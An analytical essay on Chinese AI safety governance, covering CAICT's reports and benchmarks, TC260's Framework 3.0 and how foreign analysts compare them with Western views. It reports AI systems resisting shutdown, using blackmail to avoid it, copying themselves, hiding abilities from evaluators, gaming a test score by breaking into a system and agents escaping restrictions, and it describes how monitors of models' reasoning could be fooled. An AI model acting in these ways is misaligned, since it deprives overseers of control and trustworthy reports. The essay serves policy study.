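Meanwhile, CAICT's practical work was moving towards agents. In April AIIA issued guidelines for companies that use agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. GMT8 Press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026) describes the guidelines as a framework and self-inspection rules covering an agent from deployment to retirement. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT also invited companies to register models for safety assessments in June and July. CAICT would then issue certificates and publish the results.

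The state-led benchmark announced on 13 July 2026 is a separate project. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, names the organiser as the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which, like CAICT, is under the ministry MIIT. The centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build the benchmark. The plan covers 31 risks and six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tests would give models many unusual inputs, under human oversight.

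Chen does not mention any role for CAICT. The centre justified the project by arguing that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance, a criticism that seems to include CAICT's benchmark. But CAICT itself had made a similar complaint in January, when it wrote that the industry had no authoritative, unified tests and that different institutions' results were hard to compare. A second benchmark from the same ministry could become the common standard or add another set of scores that are hard to compare with the rest.

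### Framework 3.0 and the meaning of "equal weight"

In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework is separate from CAICT's reports, but it lists the same inherent risks and raises similar concerns about agents. TC260 repeated the formula of equal weight, and in the same sentence called promoting AI innovation and development "the first task" (第一要务) and preventing risk the "starting point and end point" of its work.

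Two aims cannot literally have equal weight if one of them is the first task. Calling development the first task may be partly convention, since party leaders have done so since the early 2000s, but it also fits other officials' language. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, called promoting AI's development "the priority" in remarks republished by the World Internet Conference, while adding that it must be balanced with economic rationality and social acceptability.

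TC260's principles suggest how the formula works in practice. Officials should tolerate new technology by default and give developers room to make and correct mistakes, for example in a "sandbox", where a company tests a product under supervision. They should act promptly when a risk threatens the public's rights, the public interest, national security or human survival. On this reading, "equal weight" is closer to general permission with exceptions than to weighing each case. Like the "agile governance" of 2019, it works better for reversible harms than for irreversible ones.

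By CAICT's account, China has also made more progress in growing its AI industry than in controlling AI risks. The 2017 plan aimed for a core AI industry worth over 400 billion RMB and an ability to assess and control AI security by 2025. In its January 2026 *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* ("AI Industry Development Research Report"), CAICT expected the industry to have passed 1.2 trillion RMB in 2025, three times the target. In its safety report of the same month, it called the means of identifying and testing AI risks "seriously inadequate".

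### Loss of control, from cars to self-improving AI

Between 2023 and 2026, CAICT used the term "loss of control" in very different contexts, so the term is a good way to trace how its account of risk changed.

| Date | Source | What could go wrong | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Wang | A car crashes | Design systems so that a human can take over |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Unspecified; AI must stay under human control | Explainability, audits, risk grading |
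| December 2024 | CAICT | A system malfunctions in operation | The general four steps |
| July 2025 | CnAISDA | No mention; people may misuse frontier AI | Assess and prevent misuse |
| January 2026 | CAICT | A model resists shutdown or deceives testers; later AI may surpass humans | Tests for autonomy, safety by design, international cooperation |
| September 2026 | TC260 | Agents exceed their authority; AI escapes human control | Laws, monitoring, warnings, emergency response |

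In the 2024 report, CAICT grouped loss of control with wrong decisions as a source of "operational risk". It connected loss of control with catastrophe only in its summary of the Bletchley Declaration, which China and other countries had signed in Britain in 2023. CAICT knew about the catastrophic risk, but reported it as a concern of international summits.

By January 2026, CAICT was citing experimental evidence, including Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, even after being instructed to allow it. CAICT also cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had deliberately built a fictional scenario that left the model few other options. The test therefore shows what the model could do under pressure but doesn't estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use.

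In its industry report, CAICT added a Fudan University study in which 11 of 32 models could copy themselves. It classed self-copying, shutdown refusal and coercion as "frontier" risks, separate from "real" risks such as hallucination and leaks. The labels are a little odd, since researchers had observed all three "frontier" behaviours in existing models. In the report's outlook, CAICT called for "guarding against loss-of-control behaviour" and admitted that AI safety faced problems of theory as well as engineering.

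CAICT's published tests, however, had narrowed. ChinAI points out that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination. CAICT added a "frontier" category to the benchmark in 2025, though neither January report contains results from it.

CAICT recommended three approaches to testing models that behave well only under observation. Testers can confuse a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use. They can disguise a test of dangerous abilities as a routine task. Or they can monitor a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. All the examples came from Western companies and research groups. The third approach depends on the written reasoning being accurate, and a capable model might learn to make it misleading. CAICT also cited evidence that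 some models behave more safely when they recognise a test. If so, good results in its own assessments may be partly due to models recognising the tests.

CAICT wrote in the last pages of the safety report that future AI might surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that nobody could be sure its behaviour would match humanity's core interests. It placed this risk in the "distant future", after the short- and medium-term work on watermarks, explainability, company management and industry tests.

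Eight months later, TC260 wrote in Framework 3.0 that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the algorithms behind its own capabilities, and that this might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. The previous version, from September 2025, had added preventing loss of control as a fifth governing principle, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) noted growing concern about loss of control in that version. TC260 kept the principle in Framework 3.0 and also called for research into shared international rules on catastrophic risk. The new version describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators and, in one case, broke into a real outside system to improve a test score.

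Its proposed system of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response goes further than CAICT's advice to companies. But monitoring and warnings only help if a model cannot conceal its behavior, and an emergency response needs someone with the authority and the technical means to stop the system. CAICT's 2024 advice gives that authority to the company, which may cancel a deployment if it judges the risk too high. CAICT did not name a capability in any of these reports that would require the company to cancel.

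## How foreign analysts compare this with Western talk of catastrophic risk

Some Western laboratories have tried to name such capabilities. CAICT's January 2026 safety report describes OpenAI's framework for grading models' dangerous abilities and the work of METR, an American group that tests whether models could cause severe harm. The report lists these beside CAICT's own benchmark, which tests content, data security and ethics. Foreign analysts disagree about what such contrasts mean, partly because they compare CAICT with different parts of the West.

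### Western positions on AI risk

Many AI researchers, and the heads of some laboratories, warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently escape human control. They worry that people don't know how to give reliable goals to a system far more capable than themselves, or how to correct it if it resists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Chinese scientists also signed it, so the warning is not only Western. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the evidence for these risks inconclusive but growing. That evidence includes laboratories' own reports of models that deceived people or got around oversight.

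The European Union is more concerned with rights and product safety. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the EU's AI Act as a legal regime that protects human dignity and other rights, with duties that depend on the level of risk. Biased hiring software, which has little to do with extinction, is a central case for this approach.

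The Trump administration puts competition first. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Supporters of this position usually argue that a country that slows down alone gives the lead to its rivals. China signed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation. China can therefore look more or less cautious than "the West", depending on whether it is compared with Anthropic, the European Union or the Trump administration.

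### Foreign readings from 2021 to 2026

In *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (MacroPolo, August 2021), the China analyst Matt Sheehan compared the five requirements in CAICT and JD's white paper with foreign definitions of trustworthy AI. He found that the requirements matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and were close to the OECD's. The white paper also surveyed dozens of foreign initiatives, which Sheehan took as evidence that foreign debates reach Chinese policymakers. He expected this influence to be indirect and unlikely to stop the worst human rights abuses. The comparison is reasonable but barely covers catastrophic risk, because definitions of trustworthy AI mostly concern whether products are reliable, transparent and fair.

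In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended CAICT to Western AI safety institutes as a partner on evaluations. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* also reports that a CAICT paper on its Fangsheng platform prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concerns about AI "taking over". One Fangsheng benchmark apparently tested whether models appealed for rights. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* dates what seems to be the same paper to June 2024 and adds that CAICT called AI a "sword of Damocles". CAICT used Hinton's warning to explain why AI needed evaluation, so AI takeover was already part of its own argument six months before its December 2024 report.

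The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's official counterpart to the Western institutes, appeared at the Paris summit. CAICT is a founding member, along with Tsinghua and Peking universities, several laboratories and another institute under MIIT. After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English, and it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff.

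CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Singer and colleagues think that its leading experts are sincerely worried, but that the government probably supports it mostly because it wants to take part in global talks. Four months later, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on global risks and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

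A more systematic comparison, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, also came out in June 2025. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese documents line by line and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category except privacy. But they excluded think-tank reports, so their result applies to the policy around CAICT rather than to CAICT's own papers. They also collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since rescinded one of the main American ones.

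Jeffrey Ding read CAICT's January 2026 report largely as evidence that Chinese experts follow foreign research closely. In ChinAI, he pointed to the report's use of Stanford's AI Index and German work on attacks that bypass safeguards, and to its warning about failures of "value alignment", a term Western researchers use for making AI's goals match human ones. Ding also repeated his earlier observation that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew it in a later issue because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. CAICT's testing had therefore shifted, not simply narrowed, although the coding tests do not replace the 2024 items on seeking power.

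*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), The Straits Times' copy of a September Reuters report, cites TC260's frameworks, Xi's July call for AI to "always remain under human control" and new guidelines on agents. CNA's summary of the story (2026) contrasts an American debate about threats to humanity with the outlook in China, where policymakers largely see AI as "powerful but governable".

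The contrast is useful but easy to exaggerate. Chinese officials who plan for runaway AI evidently think it could happen, and Americans who want to slow AI development presumably think governments can still govern it. MIRI, an American research group that warns of extinction from AI, published a memo of encouraging Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. But MIRI hopes for international coordination, so it has a reason to look for such signals, and official speeches are weak evidence of what a government would give up.

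### Whether CAICT neglects catastrophic risk

The best evidence for this claim is CAICT's ranking of risks. In a separate November 2025 report, CAICT proposed prioritising risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the resulting ranking.

| Priority | CAICT's reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already visible | None given |
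| Medium | Less severe but likely | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries |
| Medium-low | Very severe but unlikely soon | Self-aware AI and loss of control |
| Low | Limited in scope or at an early stage | Experimental applications |

This order depends heavily on how much weight likelihood gets. Suppose a data leak is certain, while loss of control has a 1% chance of happening but would do 1,000 times as much damage. Loss of control would then have ten times the expected damage, yet CAICT ranks the leak first. CAICT could reply that regulators should start with harms people already suffer. It also asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

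The November report also leaves out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them in public. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In January 2026, CAICT described a global shift in attention from large-scale risks to risks that hold back industry.

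But CAICT does test for at least one danger that the British and American institutes also take seriously, the use of AI to write attack code. When it tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. Given these tests, the 2024 warning about takeover and the January 2026 discussion of models that resist shutdown, "neglect" is too strong a word, because CAICT has studied loss of control but given it a low priority.

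That priority looks less defensible after the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Both events were losses of control over existing systems, though neither was a catastrophe, so CAICT can no longer treat all loss of control as a distant problem.

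### Whether the formula puts growth first

Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. The history of China's formula of equal emphasis on development and *anquan* supports them. Singer and colleagues recount that it entered the rules on generative AI in July 2023, when officials softened a stricter draft, so it left more room for growth than before. CnAISDA's name also puts development first in Chinese and safety first in English. CAICT described a "development flywheel" that needs a "safety core" to produce sustainable growth, which makes safety a condition for growth rather than a reason to forgo it.

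The standard reply is that safety and growth do not conflict. China's vice premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. His analogy also implies slowing down when necessary, but in September 2026 China rejected American calls to slow AI development. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported this rejection alongside a warning from China's minister of state security that AI threatened the political regime. The legal scholar Zhou Hui has argued that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend dangerous AI development, which suggests that the law does not yet clearly grant that power.

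However, the Chinese government does not always put growth first. It requires chatbots to pass a security assessment before their public launch, and companies can lose business over politically sensitive answers. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) therefore describes the main Chinese debate as control against speed, and the American one as safety against speed. Lee places CAICT's parent ministry, MIIT, on the side of speed, but notes that the two camps overlap. This account explains both China's strict content rules and its lack of interest in a slowdown better than "growth first" does. The US government has shown little interest in a slowdown either. Trump wrote before meeting Xi that September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and neither government agreed to slow down.

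### Whether "controllable" means political control

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville, makes a strong case that political security comes first in China's approach to AI safety. Colville was partly replying to Carnegie's Scott Singer, who had seen a "strong similarity" between the Chinese industry commitments and international thinking on catastrophic risk. Colville pointed out that ten of the 17 original signatories had contributed to a national standard on generative AI, which puts violations of "core socialist values" first among its 31 risks. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

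According to Ryan and colleagues, the standard requires developers to exclude any data source with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" information. They must also check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes to preserve Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and praised the government's efforts instead. This was only one question, but the answers fit the sample questions closely.

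CAICT takes part in this kind of control. It tested DeepSeek's R1 model with Ant Group and found sensitive material in 6% of the model's reasoning processes, which users care about less than the final answer. ChinAI reports that CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

Most of this evidence concerns *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, rather than the word "controllable". CAICT has used "controllable" to describe both domestic supply of technology and reliable systems that people can direct. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI. It proposed two meanings: a system no longer follows set rules or human wishes, or people can no longer manage it. A chatbot that answers a forbidden question could be out of control in the first sense,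 so the term can be read politically but doesn't have to be. The agent guidelines of May 2026 clearly concern control of machines, since they give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

Ryan and colleagues go further, arguing that China defines AI safety by socialist values and political stability rather than by protecting users from harm or bias. CAICT's papers contradict this, since they cover suicide, age discrimination and car crashes. Sheehan and Singer are more accurate in saying that political content has been the main concern behind China's binding rules, while privacy, discrimination and employment have been secondary.

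The two kinds of control can also share tools. A developer that filters political material out of training data can filter out weapons instructions in much the same way, as TC260 recommended in 2025. But a model that avoids every forbidden topic may still resist shutdown, so a good score on content is weak evidence that people can control the model.

### Enforcement and internal debate

Foreign analysts work mostly from published papers, which show what CAICT recommends but not what happens when a company ignores it. CAICT does not publicly link most of its test scores to particular companies, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model that scored poorly was improved or went on sale unchanged. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. ChinAI cites an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China does not require regular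 red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. If so, much of the evidence on frontier safety is in reports that foreign analysts never see.

Disagreements inside the system are equally hard to follow. ChinaTalk describes rivalry over who would lead on AI safety, and CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government remains unclear. An early draft of TC260's technical document on generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. The committee left those risks out of its first draft of a national standard based on the document. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* records the change but doesn't explain it, and the two drafts don't show whether officials thought the risks unlikely, too hard to test or a matter for another document.
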